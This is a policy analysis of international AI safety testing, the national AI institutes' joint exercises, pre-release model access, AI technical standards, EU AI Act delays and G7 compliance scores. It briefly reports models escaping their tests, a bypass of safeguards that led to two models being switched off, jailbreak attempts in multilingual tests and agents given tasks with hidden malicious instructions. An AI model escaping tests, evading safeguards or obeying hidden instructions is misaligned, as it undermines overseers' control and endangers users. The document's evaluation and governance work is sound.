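For the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the human graders. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. Another AI model graded every answer, and then speakers of each language checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than in English. Attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules were the most likely to produce unsafe answers. In Japanese, Korean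 and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

The automatic grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The disagreements most often involved answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, many of which the automatic grader accepted. An institute that relied on automatic grading alone would have judged those models safer than they were.

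The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that some translated prompts no longer tested for misuse when used in another country. One involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Two institutes could therefore grade the same answer differently and both be right. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them. They also recommend running each test more than once, since most of their results come from a single run.

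Drawing on these lessons, the agent exercise used two automatic graders and translated their instructions as well as the tasks. Agents had simulated tools, such as an email account, and received malicious requests, harmless requests with a hidden malicious instruction, and harmless requests that were easy to handle badly. The graders disagreed with humans even more often than before, in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

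UK AISI contrasts the agents' highest pass rates with about 99% in the earlier exercise, and cautiously suggests that agents may be harder to make safe. The definition of a pass weakens this comparison. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that an agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it, but failed a harmless one if it refused. On tasks that were easy to mishandle, it also failed if it couldn't use the tools. Some failures therefore came from incompetence rather than dangerous behavior, which is one reason the graders also recorded whether an agent's reasoning made sense.

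The hacking tests were the most informative about testing methods. Britain, the EU and Australia began with identical settings: ten attempts per task, the same degree of randomness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, while more randomness lowered one model's performance and left the other's largely unchanged. The testers also found faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so these faults may have lowered some scores.

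*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes the role of every member in all three exercises. It finds that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools, and that the United States did not take part in the agent exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least part of the work, since a country that only helps write a test may be unable to repeat it alone.

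### A shared method in 2026

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint exercise after July 2025. In 2026 the Network produced guidance instead. Its first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators, came out around the time of a meeting in Seoul held alongside a machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and logging and debugging. Most of these had caused problems in the pilot. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States influenced the shared method even though it missed the last exercise.

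Several members also published their own advice. The French institute advises evaluators who have too little time or computing power to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. These questions are awkward for an institute that tests a model just before launch, because the company decides the next step.

### Getting a model before release

The models named in the joint exercises had published weights, so the institutes could test them without permission. To test an unreleased model, they need the developer to give them access.

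In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. NIST describes the tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both companies had signed agreements with the American institute that August, covering access to their models before and after release. The testers had each model for "a limited period". The o1 tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, according to the technical report by NIST (2024).

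The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Claude model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), so the testing was less joint than the name might suggest. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic could have used the findings before launch, but the public could not. The British parliamentarians complained of the same timing problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

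Neither institute can stop a launch. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and their own ministers, but the company decides whether to go ahead. A developer might well fix a weakness the testers reported and still launch on the planned day, in which case outsiders would not see that the testing had an effect.

Developers face no penalty for refusing access. When developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing were slow to open their models to Britain's institute, the government had no law to compel them. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that Britain seemed to be moving away from making such testing compulsory. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

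The American process under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, according to Federico Fusco's comparison of national rules, reported by Biometric Update. The US government does have stronger powers, and in June 2026 it issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. But it acted after the models' release, following a reported bypass of their safeguards, and it was unclear what evidence the government had and who could review it. A published test by an institute would have helped to answer both questions.

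There is a case for keeping testing voluntary. Companies benefit from it, because governments know things about weapons that private firms don't. At the Network's launch, the American institute set up a task force with the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and developers may well want that help. Compulsory testing might get an institute a model by a deadline, but without the cooperation of the engineers who built it.

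The objection is that needing a company's consent can shape what testers report. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research showing that evaluators who depend on a company's systems come under pressure to avoid findings that might lead it to deny them access next time. This can happen without any threat. CNA reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. That would let them see far more, but the company would still grant the access and could withdraw it.

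### What autumn 2026 added

The British institute has made agreements with individual partners. It signed one with Australia's new institute that provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024, on terms set out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on standards that would let each recognise the other's security practices. On testing, they promise only "exploring" coordinated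 evaluations, which is a weak commitment for close allies whose institutes had already taken part in two large exercises together.

The signatories of the Paris declaration of 9 November made a firmer promise, agreeing to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. According to the copy posted by the Dutch government, the purpose is "to ensure comparability", and the public repository could hold benchmarks, attack protocols and test results. The pilot suggests that such a format would need to include the instructions, the number of examples, the length limit and the scoring rule, because a score of 83 on SQuAD 2.0 would be nearly useless to another institute without them.

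Nobody has yet said what counts as sensitive. The Canadian institute, in its contribution to the Network's 2026 advice, argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as test data on weapons and hacking, and ways of breaking safeguards. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover the dangers that companies' capability thresholds mostly address, so the repository could end up without the results that bear on a model's release.

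Another difficulty is that only four of the nine signatory states (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) belong to the Network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU. Neither Singapore, which ran more of the joint testing than anyone else, nor the United States signed.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Britain's institute is also expected to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, two weeks after Burnham spoke. In October the institute had described a slower process, in which it would first work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical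 standards". Anything it publishes before Miami is therefore likely to be an early draft that few developers or governments support.

Such a draft has some chance at the G20, whose leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles that their ministers agreed in Chapel Hill. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the Principles discourage new regulators for AI and ask governments to work more closely with industry on vetting new technology. Voluntary test methods would fit both requests, and the American hosts might accept them because they impose no obligations. China would be a bigger problem, since it belongs to the G20 but not to the Network. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's effort needs both Washington and Beijing.

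The ten members have made some progress towards a shared norm on testing methods. They have written down how to run a comparable test, and their reports describe in detail what went wrong in earlier ones. This probably would not have happened without the Network, since one institute working alone had no reason to discover that its answer limit was lowering its score by six points. For testing before release, the institutes have bilateral arrangements that each developer can accept, narrow or decline. The leaders of Canada, Australia and Singapore, three of the countries whose institutes did this work, signed the September call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which suggests that their institutes could not already count on it.

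## How promises become technical standards

The AI institutes' testing guidance is voluntary. A formal technical standard comes from a standards body, where experts draft a text and members vote on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. In Europe, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC share an AI committee called JTC 21, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. In an October 2026 statement, the G7 chair named all of these bodies, as Akinai reports, but did not ask any of them for a particular standard.

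### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and the IEC are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain. A standard normally goes through six stages there.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | A national body or committee suggests a subject, and members vote on whether to start | About three months |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | A year or more |
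| Committee review | National bodies comment until they have settled most objections | Two to four months a round |
| Enquiry | Every national body votes, after collecting comments at home | Three months, plus time to answer comments |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | Two months |
| Publication | Staff edit the text and put it on sale | A few weeks |

At the enquiry stage, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The whole process takes about three years. The European Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

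CEN and CENELEC use much the same stages. Once they approve a standard, every national member must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. JTC 21 adopts SC 42's international standards where they fit and writes its own to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Unlike CEN and CENELEC, ETSI lets companies join directly. Its technical committees can approve a specification themselves, and only a full European Standard needs a vote by national bodies.

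### Who sits on the committees and who pays

Employers usually pay the experts who write the drafts, because the standards bodies don't. This favours companies that can spare an engineer for years of meetings. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most of JTC 21's more than 200 experts came from industry, and defended this as a "functional feature" of technical work.

Thirteen months later the European Commission described the membership differently to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, but the result also depends on who answered, and an independent could be a consultant with industry clients. The Commission has no official statistics, and the membership list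 does not show who employs each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint started the inquiry, wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

The committee's minutes are not public either. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied and asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

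Standards bodies have a commercial interest in standards because they often sell the ones they write. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which are written at the European Commission's request to support EU law (Euronews, 2024). A reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 would make about 3,650 of them free, according to Gândul's Romanian report *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. Someone would have to replace any income the bodies lost.

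The EU already funds some of the groups with less influence over standards. It gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations representing consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small firms, to cover standards on all subjects, not only AI. One of the four, Small Business Standards (SBS), chairs the JTC 21 working group on quality and risk management, which gives small firms some influence. SBS argues for more in its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

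### What happened to one promise

The first action in the G7's Hiroshima code is about assessing and reducing risk throughout development. The nearest international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. It covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records through which an organisation controls its work on AI. To meet it, a company has to:

- set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
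- design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results;
- estimate how likely each risk is, and its consequences for the company, for individuals and for society;
- repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change;
- keep records of all this.

An auditor can check every item on that list. A company that assessed a model informally before launch could claim to have honoured the Hiroshima code, but it would fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit if it had never written down its criteria or had substantially changed the model without reassessing it.

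Technical standards omit some of the content of international statements. The Hiroshima code lists dangers that developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves, and it asks for independent outside testing. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which dangers to look for and whether to use outside testers, because the standard has to suit a law firm that summarises contracts with a chatbot as well as a frontier developer. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, just as the Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds.

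The G7 deserves little credit for the gain in precision, because its code came out only two months before the standard, which SC 42 had been drafting for years.

The two texts also define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives. In the EU's AI Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Commission called this difference "foundational" when it ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to have a quality management system. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July with the sentence "This standard changes everything", which seems overstated for a document about governance, documentation and life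 cycle control.

### Managing risk and measuring models

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover how an organisation works. A measurement standard would instead specify how to test what a model can do, including which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers. A company could have excellent procedures and still run a bad test, and the institutes' joint exercises showed how easily a test can go wrong.

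Management standards are easier to finish because people can agree that a company should keep records without agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result. When Commission officials reviewed JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Their checklist includes reproducible tests and requirements on the product rather than the company. Yet the first standard to pass covers the company, because that is what Article 17 regulates.

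The table shows the documents that come closest to frontier models.

| Document | State in late 2026 | What it covers | Use for frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages AI | Applies, but without named dangers or thresholds |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Cybersecurity of AI from design to disposal | Protects a model from attack, but does not test what it can do |
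| EN 18286 | Published July 2026 | Quality management for providers of high-risk systems | Written for a different part of the law |
| prEN 18282 | Draft in mid-2026 | Cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Limited for the same reason |
| ITU security standards for AI agents | 25 work items under way | Identity, permissions, monitoring and suspension of agents | Relevant to July's break-in, but mostly unfinished |

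The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has 25 items, up from eight a year earlier, according to Biometric Update. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the European cybersecurity text was still a draft in July.

None of these bodies appears to have published a standard for measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. ISO and the IEC published a specification in 2022 for measuring how accurately a model sorts things into categories, but it doesn't cover either of these abilities. To test for dangerous capabilities, testers have the institutes' guidance and the developers' own methods.

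### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but a customer can write one into a contract, and then the supplier has to follow it or lose the sale. A government department can do the same when it buys AI. An insurer can ask for a certificate before covering a company, or charge more without one.

All three depend on certification, in which an outside auditor inspects a company against the standard and returns regularly. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for these auditors. Certification gives ISO/IEC 42001 an outside check, which the OECD's reporting form lacks, but the auditor checks the management system. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, well before its models broke out of their tests, so it was no better a guide to containment than the company's OECD report.

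The EU offers a stronger incentive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if the text reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity".

If a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, regulators must start by assuming that its quality management meets Article 17. A firm that designs its own system may be just as lawful, but it has to prove it. The presumption covers only Article 17, so a firm that follows the standard would still have to show that its software was accurate and secure. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations, describes harmonised standards as "the cornerstone" of efficient compliance, which seems plausible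 for a small company without a legal department.

EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it was the first under the AI Act. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. For frontier models, the EU relies on a code of practice instead.

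### What the delays did to the law

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, robustness and human oversight, according to The European Files. They were due in spring 2025. In October 2025, with most of them still unfinished, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional". A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed texts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

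In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of its AI law by adopting the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). In the preamble, legislators give late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit, which were to apply from August 2026, now start in December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys now start a year late, in August 2028.

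The delay also has a lasting effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. The new dates are also fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

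### Can standards keep up with models?

This procedure may be too slow for AI. EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect, and Anthropic went through nine numbered versions of its safety framework in less time. The Commission's reform is meant to cut the average time from six years to four, which would still be longer than EN 18286 took. A committee that started work today on a test for current models could easily finish after those models had left the market.

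One reply is to use provisional standards in the meantime. Under the October 2026 proposal, companies could rely on interim outputs from the standards bodies and, under certain conditions, on technical specifications written elsewhere. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) says the Commission could also send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so for the AI Act. Interim texts are quicker partly because fewer people have to agree to them, which also leaves them more open to the complaint about who took part.

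A standard could also specify the testing method without naming a particular test. Suppose a 2023 rule had required models to score below 60% on a named hacking benchmark. It would be useless once every model scored 95%. A rule would last much longer if it required testers to use tasks that the best available model still fails at least a fifth of the time, allow ten attempts at each, and report the token limit. I think this is the most convincing of the replies, and the institutes' guidance already goes in this direction. But two developers could follow the method with different task sets, and their results would not be comparable unless somebody also updated a shared set. The standard would also contain no threshold, so it could not be used to decide whether to release a model.

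Government institutes could write the first draft and hand it to a standards body. There is a good precedent in cybersecurity. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for building AI systems securely. Britain turned them into a code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI published a specification based on the code that April. That specification has since become the European Standard in the table. This is also the clearest case of a non-binding international text becoming a technical standard, although the guidelines came from security agencies rather than a summit.

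Cybersecurity standards could draw on decades of settled practice. Much less exists for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and testers would want to keep parts of the method secret, which is difficult in a standard that anyone can buy.

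## What the G7 compliance scores measure

Technical standards take years to write, and most summit promises never become standards. But a government can keep many of these promises by itself within months, for example by paying for a training programme, so anyone can check a year later whether it did. The G7 Research Group has published such checks every year since 1996, and its scores are the strongest numerical evidence that the statements work.

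In December 2025, Kirton put G7 members' average compliance with the AI commitments assessed since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects over the summits' whole history. He concluded that G7 governments do what their leaders promise. Nobody can punish a member for breaking a G7 promise, so 92% is impressive if the score measures how well members keep their promises.

The group has no obvious reason to flatter governments. Its analysts produce the reports as volunteers, without direct funding. They gave the United States the lowest possible score on three of the 20 promises they assessed from the 2025 Kananaskis summit.

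At the Elmau summit in 2015, Chancellor Angela Merkel put the G7's compliance rate at about 80%, citing the University of Toronto, and added that Germany, with 87%, "comes off pretty well". A head of government who quotes her country's score in public has at least a small reason to keep it up, so the scoring itself may help summit texts influence what governments do.

### How a promise gets its score

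After each summit, the group breaks the leaders' documents into single commitments and selects some of them to follow. It chose 20 of the 148 from Kananaskis, according to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. Analysts then searched public documents and press reports for relevant actions between 18 June 2025, the day after the summit, and 1 June 2026. For each promise, they gave each of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) one of three scores:

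- +1 for full compliance;
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress;
- −1 for doing nothing, or for acting against the promise.

One of the Kananaskis promises was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including help with access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is therefore:

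(6 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = +0.75

To convert this to a percentage, the group adds 1 and divides by 2:

(0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875, or 88% after rounding

That percentage is higher than the share of members that kept the promise in full, because partial compliance counts as 50%. Six of the eight members, or 75%, did so, and the other two kept part of the promise. If all eight had kept only part, the promise would still have scored 50%. The all-time average of 78% corresponds to a score of about +0.56, which members could reach by complying fully 56 times out of 100 and partly the other 44.

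### The four assessments behind the 92%

Kirton's average for AI comes from four assessments, one from each of four summits. The leaders made 32 AI commitments in total at those summits. The table lists the four assessments, followed by three later ones. The last column gives the average for everything the group assessed from the same summit. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report that average for summits since 2021.

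| Summit | What the assessed promise was about | Score | All subjects, same summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Retraining programmes for people at risk of being left out | 75% | – |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Exploring ways to share AI research and best practice | 100% | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Rallying partners around a "human centric approach" to AI before a meeting in Paris | 94% | 90% |
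| Hiroshima, 2023 | Telling ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% | 96% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Making AI foster equal opportunities at work | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Investing in AI programmes for small firms | 88% | 80% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Using AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% |

None of the seven promises required a government to act directly on the safety of a frontier model. The Hiroshima promise came closest, since it led to the code of conduct for developers. But the leaders had asked only for a process of discussion by the end of 2023. The ministers delivered one, so the score would presumably still have been 100% if the resulting code had been useless.

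With only four assessments, one generous score can change the average a lot. The Biarritz promise was only to continue exploring, which a government could hardly fail to do. If compliance with that promise had been scored at 60%, the average would have been 82%.

Adding the three later assessments lowers the AI average only to 91%. The comparison with 78% is weaker, because G7 members have recently scored higher on almost everything. The AI promises scored two to eight points higher than other promises from the same summit, not fourteen as Kirton's two averages suggest. With one or two assessments per summit, a gap that small could easily be due to which promises were chosen.

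The promises selected from the Kananaskis summit also included none on AI safety. Two of the 20 were explicitly about AI, and a third, on closing digital divides, came from the leaders' AI statement. The analysts had few safety promises to choose from, because most of that statement concerned AI adoption. They could have picked the promise to publicise the Hiroshima reporting form, but scoring it would have revealed little about safety.

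### What earns full marks

At the 2024 Apulia summit, G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in employment. They set no amount or target, so the analysts had to decide what would count as keeping the promise. For a +1, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) requires four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change work or setting up retraining programmes, over eleven months. Going to a meeting or expressing support is a weak action, and four weak actions are enough for a 0. Seven of the eight members scored +1, and France scored 0.

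The actions listed for the United States include up to $458 million in funding and $500 million in loans for a chip plant that the South Korean company SK Hynix is building in Indiana. The plant should bring close to 1,000 jobs, but the money comes from a law that Congress passed in 2022, two years before the Apulia summit. The analysts also listed the launch of the International Network of AI institutes and its first joint testing exercise, which have little to do with equal opportunities at work.

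In January 2025, the new US administration repealed President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In April, it withdrew a memorandum on how government agencies should manage AI's risks. The analysts recorded both actions, decided that they did not "directly undermine equal opportunities", and gave the United States +1. That score was defensible given the question they had set, especially as a presidential order that April expanded AI education. But the 94% alone does not show that a member with full marks had just repealed its main policy on AI safety.

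Canada's actions raise the same timing problem as the chip plant. For example, Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with money from a budget announced two months before the summit.

The lists can also overstate how much a government did. The EU's list includes a €108 million package of digital spending dated 4 July 2024. It also has separate entries for €55 million, €25 million, €20 million and €8 million, which have the same date, add up to €108 million and come from the same press release. The EU had enough other programmes that this probably didn't affect its score, but for a member with only two or three real programmes, double counting could turn a 0 into a +1.

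The group also scores the G20, and the average for a G20 promise on AI was even higher. At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". According to *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), 18 of the 20 members, including China and Russia, had earned +1 by May 2024. Argentina and Mexico scored 0, which made the members' average 95%.

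A verbal affirmation counts as an action under the rules for that assessment, and an action "does not have to be a new initiative". The actions listed for China are speeches, meetings and agreed texts, including Xi Jinping's talks with President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration and a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Canada and Argentina also got credit for the resolution, which a country could support just by not objecting.

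China's score is fair because the commitment was to hold talks, which China did. The score does not measure whether Chinese developers test their models before release, and the same is true of the other 17 members with full marks.

### Promises that governments would have kept anyway

A group of governments could have perfect compliance even if none of its promises had any effect. Suppose a government already plans to spend €100 million on testing AI models next year. If its leader promises €90 million at the summit, the government scores +1 for spending what it would have spent anyway. If its leader promises €200 million instead, and the government raises its spending to €150 million, it scores 0, although the promise has produced an extra €50 million for testing.

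The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement. The Chayeses argued that states usually fall short because the wording is unclear or because they lack money and staff, in which case help and regular reporting would work better than punishment.

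Downs and his colleagues agreed that compliance was high but disputed that this made enforcement unnecessary. States help write the treaties they sign, and those treaties often require little more than the states would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as the gap between what a treaty requires and what a state would otherwise do. A deeper agreement gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

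This applies more strongly to G7 statements, where a single reluctant government can insist on a weaker verb. The Kananaskis scores fit the pattern. Members scored 100% on "taking actions that support biological diversity", which almost any environmental programme would satisfy. They scored 31%, the lowest of the 20 results, on a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with criteria that "constitute a minimum threshold" for the market. France, Germany and Japan scored −1 on that promise, and no member scored +1. Of the 20, it was the closest in form to a safety standard for AI, because governments had to agree on a shared minimum. A single promise about minerals is weak evidence, though, and a precise promise is easier to fail than a vague one even when both require the same effort.

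One reply to Downs and his colleagues, suggested by the Chayeses' approach, is that a shallow promise can be the first step towards a deeper one. The Hiroshima process, for example, grew from discussions into a code and a reporting form. Downs and his colleagues could answer that the code and the form are also shallow, because neither requires a developer to hold back a model.

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the compliance comes from selection. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for things like imports were less likely to impose restrictions than countries that had not. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that most of this difference arose because the countries that accepted were already the ones likely to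 comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They compared countries that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that had not and still found an effect, so selection can explain a lot of the compliance but not all of it.

Nobody can repeat that comparison with the G7 scores, because all eight members make every promise and the analysts score no one else. Scoring a few similar countries, such as Australia and South Korea, on the same AI promises would be an improvement. If those countries had supported AI in small firms as much as the G7 members did, the Kananaskis promise probably added little.

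A promise that matches a government's current plans might still be useful if it made those plans harder for the next government to drop. The American case is discouraging, since Biden agreed to the Apulia text in June 2024 and his successor repealed the AI order seven months later. But the G7 leaders had never specifically promised to keep that order, so the repeal is only weak evidence that summit promises can't bind a new government.

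### From Évian to Bangkok

Another way to look for an effect is to follow one request from the summit text to what officials did next. At Évian, for example, the G7 leaders asked finance officials for more discussion of AI's risks and more information sharing by the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers on the security of the financial system. Four months later, on 15 October, the ministers approved the Bangkok exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks.

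The G7's planned exercises against AI cyberattacks are a concrete result by the standards of G7 statements, because officials will revise their manuals afterwards. Private financial institutions may join ministries and central banks in some of the exercises, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that possible scenarios include an attacker using AI to strengthen a cyberattack and an attack on AI infrastructure itself. The exercises will prepare banks and ministries for an attack, but they don't require AI developers to do anything before releasing a model.

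The leaders' request may have led to the exercises, but G7 finance officials had already been holding cyber exercises for years. The timing, the subject and the ministries involved all suggest a link, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, described the plan as exercises "on frontier AI". In April 2024, 23 financial authorities had rehearsed their response to a large attack across all the G7 countries, and the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2024) wrote at the time that G7 authorities "routinely exercise". In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) urged governments to deal with the new cyber risks that AI might create.

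The group finished another exercise on 18 May 2026, a month before Évian, and adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often (Bank of Canada, 2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) welcomed the work and said it looked forward to deepening cooperation through the group as the United States prepared to take over the G7 presidency. More exercises were therefore planned regardless of what the leaders wrote in June, but neither announcement mentions AI in connection with the strategy.

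The finance ministers had also discussed frontier AI before the summit. In Paris on 18 May, they agreed to share information and draw up concrete measures against cyberattacks that use the most advanced models, according to Adnkronos' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026). Katayama's account of the next day's talks, in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026), gives Anthropic's model Mythos as an example of what had prompted them. The Thai newspaper The Nation reports that she wanted the G7 to reach a decision by the June summit.

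The leaders' request for more information sharing repeated what their own ministers had agreed a month earlier. The ministers' work most likely shaped the leaders' sentence. The summit may still have helped by giving officials a date to work towards, as Katayama evidently hoped, and by keeping the subject on their agenda afterwards. In July she told Jiji Press that the G7 would look at common standards for AI security in finance, according to The Nation's *G7 to discuss AI cyber defence standards for financial institutions*. By then, Japan's financial regulator was already considering using advanced AI models in its own drills.

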